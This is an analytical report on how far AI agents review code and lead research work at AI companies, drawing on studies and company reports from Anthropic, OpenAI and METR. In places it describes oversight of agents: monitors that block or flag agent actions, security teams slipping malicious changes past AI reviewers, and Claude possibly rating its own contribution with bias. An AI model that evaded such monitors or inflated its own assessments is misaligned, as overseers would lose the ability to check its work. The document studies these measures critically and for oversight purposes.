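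*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a similar pattern for merged work. In the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of human ones were merged without human review. When an agent's pull request did get human review, the only reviewer was most often the person who had started the agent. Although this reviewer didn't write the code, they may not notice that it solves the wrong problem if they described the task badly. A colleague with a different idea of the task is more likely to ask whether the code does what was needed.

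*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests by agents, in which 79% showed neither a round of feedback and revision nor any edits by a reviewer. People had visibly shaped 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot, but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Many Codex users probably revised the work with the agent before opening a pull request, which GitHub's records wouldn't show, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that they cared less about their code.

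The tracking site Amplifying has more recent figures for Codex. Half of the merged Codex pull requests it tracked from late August to late October 2026 were merged within about eight minutes. In its more detailed sample, someone other than the author had reviewed 19% of the pull requests, or 29% in projects that belonged to companies or had at least ten stars. These figures are rough. The detailed sample may not be typical, because the site's broader count found a review record of any kind, including by bots, for only 3.5% of merged Codex pull requests.

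All of these studies count reviews recorded on GitHub. If someone reads an agent's code in an editor and then merges it, they have judged the code themselves, but the data look the same as if they had merged it unread. The records are therefore better evidence that code is often merged without a second person's review than that it is merged without any review.

### From AI comments to AI approval

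Before code changes are merged at Anthropic, automated reviewers check them for bugs and security flaws. Based on a retrospective test, the company estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users.

This supports adding an AI reviewer more strongly than it supports removing the human one. The bugs behind past incidents had all got past the checks in place at the time, so the analysis shows that Claude can catch some bugs those checks missed. It doesn't show how many of the bugs people normally catch Claude would miss. The estimate would also be too high if the reviewers in the test could consult records of the same incidents, as the company's current reviewers can.

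In March 2026, Anthropic was using AI code review alongside human review. The share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it introduced the tool to 54% afterwards. The tool once flagged a one-line change that would have broken logins to a service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. Staff marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong, though they may have ignored some without marking them. The tool would not approve changes because that was "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

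Five months later, Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* reported that AI reviewers could approve some code changes at Anthropic. The company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical parts. It logs each automated approval with the reasons for it, and people examine a sample weighted towards riskier changes. New AI reviewers start by posting comments for a person to approve, and the security team tests them by trying to slip malicious changes past them.

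Clinton, a deputy chief of information security at Anthropic, also writes that engineers own the final approval. This is true in that a person remains accountable, but if AI reviewers approve a low-risk change and nobody samples it, no person has judged that change. People have decided in advance which kinds of change to let through, as they do with permission settings. Sampling can show that a rule is too loose, but only after some of the changes are in use.

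An internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that staff use through Slack, now merges more than half of Anthropic's code. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that it lands 65% of product engineering pull requests on the team that builds Claude Code. These figures are closer to measuring who accepts code than the share of code Claude writes, but they still don't show who made the decision, because an agent can merge a change that an engineer has approved. Clinton doesn't give the share of changes that AI reviewers approved on their own.

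Other companies are also automating the approval of code changes. Clinton reports that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. GitHub's Copilot reviewer has been able to approve pull requests since September 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off until an administrator turns it on, and that administrator may never see the changes Copilot approves.

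Independent evidence on AI reviewers is less favorable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found a merge rate of 45% for those reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68% for those reviewed only by people. This difference doesn't show that AI review caused the failures, since maintainers may not bother to review a change they don't want. The study also looked at 98 pull requests that closed without a merge after review by AI alone, and in 60% of them, no more than 30% of the AI comments were useful. This sample included only failed pull requests and covered a range of tools, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures for its own system. It does suggest that companies should test an AI reviewer on their own code before they let it approve anything.

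### What an approval under a person's name means

An approval from a person's account may not have been made by a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the records of Bashi AI, a London financial software startup with three engineers. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions that wrote, reviewed and merged code through Manji's own GitHub account.

From 3 October 2026, branch protection required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main code. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges over the next two weeks met this requirement. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Sometimes the agent passed on Manji's decision, and sometimes it made the decision itself. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded who made each decision, so we can't tell how many of the 71 changes a person accepted.

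The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but AI was involved in some of those too. One of the two engineers told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the findings, settled the final wording and decided whether to block the change. But anyone who mainly checks an agent's findings can easily miss problems the agent missed.

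If people at other companies work like this, counts of human review overstate how much people read. The 68% at the company studied by He and colleagues could include approvals that an agent drafted or even submitted, although the researchers tried to screen out automated ones.

A yes-or-no approval can also omit part of the reviewer's judgment. The same engineer approved two changes at Bashi AI on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

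Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. In one case the automated checks had passed, but the engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times. Just reading the change added little, and one engineer compared it to how a model would read. We can't generalize from two people answering their manager's questions, but their account suggests that a company could hand over much of the line-by-line reading to AI tools and lose little, as long as someone still has time to try the code out.

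## How much research work AI leads inside AI companies

Code review records show who accepted individual changes, but coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also design experiments, watch training runs, interpret results and choose what to try next. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of all this work their agents do. Both drew on a framework Epoch AI had published three months earlier.

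### Epoch AI's automation scale

Economists who study automation often break jobs into tasks. Many use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs, but its task descriptions are too broad for tracking AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Epoch AI also rated, from 0 to 5, how far it thinks current AI automates each task. The table describes the levels and applies them to an invented case, an engineer who needs a data pipeline (a chain of programs that collects and cleans training data).

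| Level | AI's part in the work | The data pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | None | The engineer designs, writes and runs it without AI |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | She asks a chatbot for the name of a function |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts some cleaning steps, and she corrects them line by line |
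| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI writes each stage to her instructions, and she chooses the filtering rules |
| AL4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for a pipeline that removes low-quality documents. AI designs, builds and tests it, and she checks some of the output before using it |
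| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI builds the pipeline and puts it into use without her checking it |

Between AL3 and AL4, planning moves from the engineer to the agent. At AL3 the engineer decides what counts as a low-quality document, and therefore what the model learns from. At AL4 the agent decides this unless she specifies a rule or objects to the one it chose. She still decides whether to accept the work, so "leads" sounds stronger than its definition. Epoch AI's level 4 is closer to level 3 on the scale that Choudhuri and colleagues used for Microsoft developers, because the work still needs a person's approval. As with approvals of code, the level doesn't show how carefully that person checked.

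Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It tried to split any task whose parts AI would probably automate at very different times. It also went into more detail on tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about them.

### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies the scale to the company's own work. In July 2026 Anthropic sampled 20% of its staff each week and collected about 15,000 tasks in model development from work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped the tasks into 542 kinds of work, some broad and some narrow. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, reports 378 kinds at the narrowest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed,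 and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level on the scale.

Because Anthropic started from what staff were working on, rather than from AI usage logs, it could also count work in which AI had little or no part. But its sources are written records, so they omit decisions that nobody wrote down.

Anthropic found that Claude led about 26% of its model development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. According to IT之家, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so between 64% and 74% was at AL3, where AI does large parts of the work while a person directs it closely.

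How much judgment the 26% involves depends on which kinds of work Claude led. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk as a move from "collaborates" to "leads" on consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. If Claude led only debugging, data cleaning and the upkeep of training runs, people could still be making every such decision. The same share would involve much more judgment if Claude had begun to lead the choice of experiments.

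Anthropic also published figures on supervision, which matter because a person is supposed to supervise work at AL4. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions by agents on its systems. A real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 of the actions, IT之家 reports. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week. The 50 or so flagged transcripts with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person. These systems look for dangerous behavior, not poor research, and the engineer who started an agent may be watching it too. Still, other AI systems do most of the company's additional checking of its agents.

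### How a weighted index rises

Suppose a company does only three kinds of research work. The index weights each kind by its share of the work in July, when the company drew up the list.

| Kind of work | Weight | Level in February | Level in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 50% | AL3 | AL4 |
| Monitoring training runs | 30% | AL3 | AL3 |
| Choosing the next experiment | 20% | AL2 | AL2 |

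The share of work that AI leads rises from 0% to 50% because one kind of work, which carries half the total weight, moves from level 3 to level 4. The weighted average level rises much less, from 2.8 to 3.3 (0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2). How the company chooses experiments has not changed. Anthropic's jump from under 1% to 26% could similarly come from many kinds of work that were already just below the threshold for AI-led work in February.

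The list and its weights stay fixed so that any rise in the share of work AI leads has to come from changes in how people do the tasks on the list. Suppose the company writes much more code in August, so that coding makes up 70% of the work and the other two kinds make up 20% and 10%. With updated weights, AI would now lead 70% of the work, even though its role in each kind of task had not changed.

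A frozen list of tasks leaves out new work. Suppose the index is still 50%, but staff now spend a quarter of their effort on something that hardly existed before, such as reconciling the conflicting results of several agents, and do it mostly by themselves. AI then leads only 37.5% of the work that people actually do (50% of the remaining three quarters). If agents did the new work almost alone, the index would instead be too low. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list of human tasks would miss completely. As a smaller example, it says that AIs may not need memos summarising findings if they have other ways to communicate with each other.

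Anthropic made its list in July, so it presumably had to reconstruct the February level of each kind of work. Using a July list could make the rise look larger or smaller than it was, because the list leaves out work that people had stopped doing by July and probably includes some that became worthwhile only because Claude could do it.

Benjamin Todd extrapolates from this trend that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The first forecast extends a rise that Anthropic has measured, though the rise could slow once most of the remaining tasks depend on taste. The second is more speculative. The share of work at AL5 was still zero in August, so there is no trend in full automation to extend.

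### Can Claude grade Claude?

A Claude model rated how much of the work Claude led, which is a reason to doubt the ratings. Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff. The model and a staff member chose exactly the same level 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members.

People agreed with Claude more than with each other, which is what we'd expect from a judge that picks the most common answer. Suppose three engineers rate a task 3, 3 and 4. One of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), but a model that answers 3 matches two of the three engineers (67%). The comparison suggests that Claude follows the middle of staff opinion fairly well, and that its rating is probably more useful than a randomly chosen engineer's.

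The low agreement among staff is harder to dismiss. If two people who know the work choose different levels about two times in three, there may be no clear correct answer for the model to give. Many of these disagreements may be by only one level, but that can still change the headline figure, which depends on the line between AL3 and AL4.

Chance also accounts for some of the 59%. Two raters who each assigned levels at random, with 65% of the work at AL3, 26% at AL4 and the rest at AL2, would agree about half the time. Pairs of staff agreed less often than that, so staff probably spread their ratings more widely than Claude did. That would make chance agreement between Claude and staff somewhat rarer.

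None of this shows whether the errors lean in one direction, which is the worry when Claude grades Claude. If staff would have moved a quarter of the AL4 work down to AL3 and moved nothing up to AL4, the 26% would fall to about 20%. Claude's ratings might be biased in favor of Claude models. The written record could also mislead an unbiased grader, because an agent's transcript contains every step it took, while a researcher may write down little of a week's thinking.

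Bias is a less convincing explanation for the rise. A constant bias toward Claude would have inflated the February figure too, but the judge put less than 1% of the work at AL4 that month. The bias would have had to grow, perhaps because staff did more of their work through Claude by August and so left more evidence of its contribution. That could explain part of the 25-percentage-point increase, but probably not most of it.

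Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations similar access to its internal risk assessors so that they can monitor metrics like these. The evaluators could test the index by rating a sample of the work themselves before seeing Claude's ratings.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has met the goal it set in autumn 2025 of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

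The definition covers execution and perhaps some planning, but a person still has to supply a well-defined task. A system could therefore meet the definition without being able to tell whether a task is worth doing.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than humans worked. Jungco (2026) cautions in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the figure can easily sound like three extra researchers for each human one. A researcher who sets four agents to work on the same bug for six hours uses 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays, even if she keeps only one fix.

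The ratio is also an average, which a few heavy users can raise. The median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at OpenAI's public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, so the typical researcher probably had fewer than 3.1 agent-workdays per day. "Researcher" here covers anyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

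The most direct evidence about delegation is how often people stepped in. OpenAI had an AI classifier sort tasks by how long they would take a person, then judge whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Tasks that take a few days, the length OpenAI uses to define a research intern, presumably need even more.

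Even that figure may understate how much help agents need in research generally. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and these are usually easier to specify and check than open-ended ones. On the other hand, an intervention may be as small as supplying a missing file name. The figure doesn't separate this from a researcher rejecting the agent's whole approach, which would be much stronger evidence of who was exercising judgment.

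### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of research work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, but technical help and the monitoring of training runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output.

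Planning's small share of agents' tokens fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens of code and makes ten recommendations of 300 tokens each about which experiment to run next, planning accounts for about 3% of its output. A researcher who followed all ten would have relied on the agent's advice for every decision about direction. The small share shows that OpenAI's researchers don't use agents mainly for planning, but agents could influence many of their plans without raising that share much.

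Technical help is a less obvious case of delegated judgment. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Its staff say that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting, so researchers probably get answers faster. But they may lose the chance for a colleague to ask whether the experiment made sense in the first place.

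OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began tracking the number in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not have caused it. More experiments mean more choices about what to run and which results to believe, whether people or agents make them.

### Why the two companies' figures can't be compared

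It is tempting to put Anthropic's 26% next to OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays and ask which company has automated more of its research. The two figures measure different things:

| | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Share of work at each automation level | Agent running time, tokens, and rates of success and intervention |
| Starting point | Tasks sampled from staff records | Use of coding agents |
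| What it took from Epoch AI | The scale from 0 to 5 | The six categories of work |
| Main evidence on human control | The level a Claude model assigns | How often someone stepped in |

AI can lead a large share of a company's work even if its agents run for few hours, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent at one company handles a quarter of the kinds of work from a one-line request and finishes each job in ten minutes. AI leads 25% of the work there, but the agents run for few hours in total. At a second company, researchers closely direct dozens of agents through long searches for bugs. The agents may run for three times as many hours as the people work, although AI leads none of the work.

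The intervention rate doesn't convert into an automation level either. At AL4, a person supervises and corrects the agent, so Anthropic could count a task as led by Claude even if someone intervened, while OpenAI would count the same task as needing help. To compare the companies, someone would have to rate samples of work from both by the same rules, preferably without knowing which company each task came from.

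### Sixteen staff and a risk report

Companies also ask their staff what AI can do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model.

METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research, such as its 2025 trial with open-source developers, had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

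The miscounted answer would hardly change the statistics. If 16 randomly chosen employees all said no to a question, as many as 17% of the whole staff could still hold the opposite view, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. The miscount does, however, raise doubts about how carefully Anthropic handled a very small set of responses.

Coarse questions are a more serious problem for measuring delegation. If people are asked only whether a model could replace a researcher, they will say no whether it does a tenth of the job or nine tenths. In a related criticism, METR said the risk report as a whole overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A scale with more steps, like Epoch AI's, shows when AI takes on more of the job, even if it can't yet replace a researcher.

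METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the risk report alone. An outside reader would have had trouble checking the report because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, its argument relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including the survey itself.

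### Does AI make staff four times as productive?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only inside the company and to selected partners. The median respondent estimated that it raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. The sample was eight times as large as the one in the February risk report, which reduces random error but not any error from respondents interpreting the question differently.

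Anthropic's technical report on the model also reported a fourfold productivity gain from a staff survey, probably the same one. In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic hadn't said what it meant by productivity, and that almost nothing was public about the survey questions or how long people had spent on them. It lists several possible meanings, including how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off, and how much longer the staff would have taken without AI to do the work they did last week.

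These measures can give very different answers for the same person. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else, and an agent now makes her coding ten times as fast. Her old workload now takes 22 hours, so by that measure she works about 1.8 times as fast. She spends the other 18 hours of her week with the agent, building tools that would have taken her 180 hours by hand. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 220 hours instead of 40, so she could truthfully report a 5.5-fold gain. But if the extra tools are worth little to her team, the company gains little more than it would from her doing her old work 1.8 times as fast.

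Redwood Research estimated the gain in the first sense at about 1.55 times, with low confidence, and suspected that well-informed Anthropic staff would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Its reasoning rested partly on how much a true fourfold gain would speed up AI progress. In its rough model, the speed of research is the speed of labor raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. Staff who worked four times as fast with the same computing power would make research about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). It didn't believe such a radical change had happened.

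Anthropic apparently used a different model, because it estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times as large to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research calculated that a gain of 5.3 times would be enough. If Anthropic's staff were answering in the sense Redwood Research prefers, the two organisations disagreed widely about what a fourfold gain means for AI progress. If the staff were giving a general impression, their figure shouldn't be used in such a calculation.

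METR recommended improving the survey with a bigger sample and finer answer options. Redwood Research was more interested in surveying a few employees who understand exactly what each kind of gain means, even if they don't represent the whole staff, and would also like an outside organisation to run the survey. Surveying those employees seems more useful for a question this easy to misread, but people who spend their time forecasting AI may share opinions that affect their answers.

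Neither approach would reveal much about delegated judgment. The engineer who writes tools in her spare 18 hours would report the same gain in output whether she specified each tool in detail or left everything to the agent. A fourfold gain is evidence that staff give agents a lot of work, while the automation levels are at least meant to describe who directs it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

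*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that until autumn 2026, most information about AI's role inside AI companies came from the companies themselves. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed around 15 staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

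METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, gives 1.9, and other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

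*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. It also reports that METR is confident the cause isn't faster growth in computing power for training, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's assessment is the best outside support for the companies' claim that agents contribute materially to research. It makes it harder to argue that the growth in delegated work is mainly dashboards and other extras.

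The estimate also bears on the argument over the fourfold gain. If the pace of progress doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Under Redwood Research's formula, staff would have to work about 4.2 times as fast to produce that increase, or about 3 to 14 times as fast with the other exponents that Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible. So a fourfold gain, which looked far too large in April, was no longer outlandish by October, at least if gains on benchmarks reflect AI progress in general. This doesn't show that the March poll was right, because Anthropic had better models by October and METR wasn't measuring the same thing.

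METR's assessment is only indirect evidence of who makes the decisions. Its headline estimate concerns how fast models improve, and researchers could double that pace while still choosing every direction themselves, if agents carried out their plans quickly enough. As Lorica notes, much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where people need less judgment to decide what counts as success.

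METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If people kept all the important decisions while agents produced more and more work, we might expect progress to stall eventually for lack of human attention, as code review began to do at Anthropic. Either the decisions people keep take little of their time, or people are delegating more of them, or the shortage of attention hasn't yet become severe. We can't tell which from the published evidence because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

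Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, and it lists the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too.

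The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account was more confident than its private one. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same risk report was just under two, and the company considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

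## Research judgment, from the next experiment to the choice of problem

METR's estimate shows that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but it doesn't show who chose the experiments behind them. To choose experiments, a researcher has to decide what to try next, what each result means, and which problem is worth working on. She can leave one of the three to an agent and keep the others. The table separates these decisions for the researcher in the earlier example, whose fine-tuned model scored badly on a benchmark.

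| Judgment | Her question | The agent advises | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Should I check the training data or the scoring program first? | It lists both options and waits | It checks the data, then moves on to the scoring |
| What a result means | The score rose after a fix to the scoring program. Was the scoring the whole problem? | It sets out two explanations with sample outputs | It reports that the scoring was the cause, and she builds on that |
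| Which problem to pursue | Is this benchmark worth another week? | It proposes three projects, and she compares them | It starts on a project it proposed, and she doesn't object |

The next step is the easiest of these to hand over without noticing, because an agent makes choices like this constantly while it works.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report on how agents are changing its research, based on usage data, interviews and a survey of 101 people. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher's agent use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. In August the figure was a little over $600. Over two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more agents working in parallel.

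The agents also needed less help. In October, of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished 46% without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Even so, an agent that finishes a three-hour task alone has chosen every step after the first instruction. These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's researchers are handing over judgment about the next step, at least within tasks they have already defined.

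In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). These results don't fit the idea that agents are good at execution and bad at judgment, because writing inference code is execution, while checking a training run can mean judging whether an odd bump in a graph matters. Many of the checks may have been simple, though, such as confirming that a run hadn't crashed.

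The survey also asked people what share of their team's headcount they would give up to use frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. The trade was hypothetical, and a team might value agents this highly just because the agents write and debug most of its code. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about careless output, or "AI slop". So they seem to delegate a great deal to agents whose judgment they don't much trust. That can be reasonable if they check the agents' conclusions, but the more agents they run at once, the less time they have to check each one.

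### Choosing the next step

Agents do best when they can immediately measure whether a step has worked. With each model release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The agent needs little judgment about results, because the timing shows whether each change helped, and none about goals, because Anthropic sets the goal.

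Most investigations don't give such quick feedback. To test next-step judgment in harder conditions, Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 detours, moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it got back on track. It showed several Claude models only the work up to each detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better next step.

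The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time. With only 129 moments, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points by chance, so the first result can't be distinguished from 50%, but the 13-point rise is probably real.

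Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the company's researchers. Suppose a researcher chooses well at 80 of every 100 decision points and a model at only 64, and their mistakes are independent. On a test of only the 20 points where the researcher went wrong, the model would still score about 64%. The test would leave out the 80 points where the researcher chose well, and the model would go wrong at about 29 of those. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, and uses the human choice only as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

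The comparison was also uneven, because the judge had evidence that the researcher's step had led to a detour but could only predict where the model's untried suggestion would have led. It may have rated almost any alternative above a step that had visibly failed, and a Claude judge may favor the way Claude models write. These biases should affect old and new models about equally, so the improvement is better evidence than either percentage. The researchers were also already working with Claude in these sessions, so some of the "human" detours may have begun as suggestions from an agent.

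The test measures the models' ability, not how much researchers delegate to them. The models made their suggestions after the sessions had ended, so no researcher could follow or reject them. A model could score 90% at a company where people choose every step themselves. To measure delegation, Anthropic would have to count how often the agent chose the direction in the original sessions and the researcher did not overrule it.

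### Agents that designed every experiment

In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with each other and decided what to try next at each step.

The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor got 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power.

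The agents spent about 800 hours on the problem, while the two researchers spent about 80 if both worked full-time for a week. But agent time is cheap, so a company deciding whether to delegate may not care much about the difference.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic says that setting this direction was their only meaningful role. The rubric settled in advance what would count as a better result, so the agents could discard bad ideas by testing them and needed less taste to pick good ones. Someone still had to think of checking whether the methods would be useful elsewhere, which the rubric couldn't show, and they didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production.

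The project shows that agents can design experiments for a researcher who has a well-posed problem and a reliable way to score the results. It was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic's researchers work this way.

### Deciding what a result means

Some researchers also leave the interpretation of results to agents. One Anthropic employee said that now "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them", about ten times faster than before. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks don't show how common this is, but someone who has lost track of the work can't easily question an agent's conclusions about it.

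Larger studies cover scientists in general, most of whom don't work on AI. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the sessions came from users on consumer plans in August and September 2026, and Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in the Claude chat product and 48.1% in Claude Code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) adds that scientists spend an estimated 27.6% of their working time on data analysis, so it makes up a larger share of their Claude sessions than of their working time.

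Data analysis ranges from drawing a graph to asking whether an effect is real, and the session shares don't separate the two. Even routine analysis involves choices that can change a conclusion, as the experiment with nearly 5,000 AI analyses of the same data showed. So a scientist who means to delegate only the calculation may also delegate part of the interpretation.

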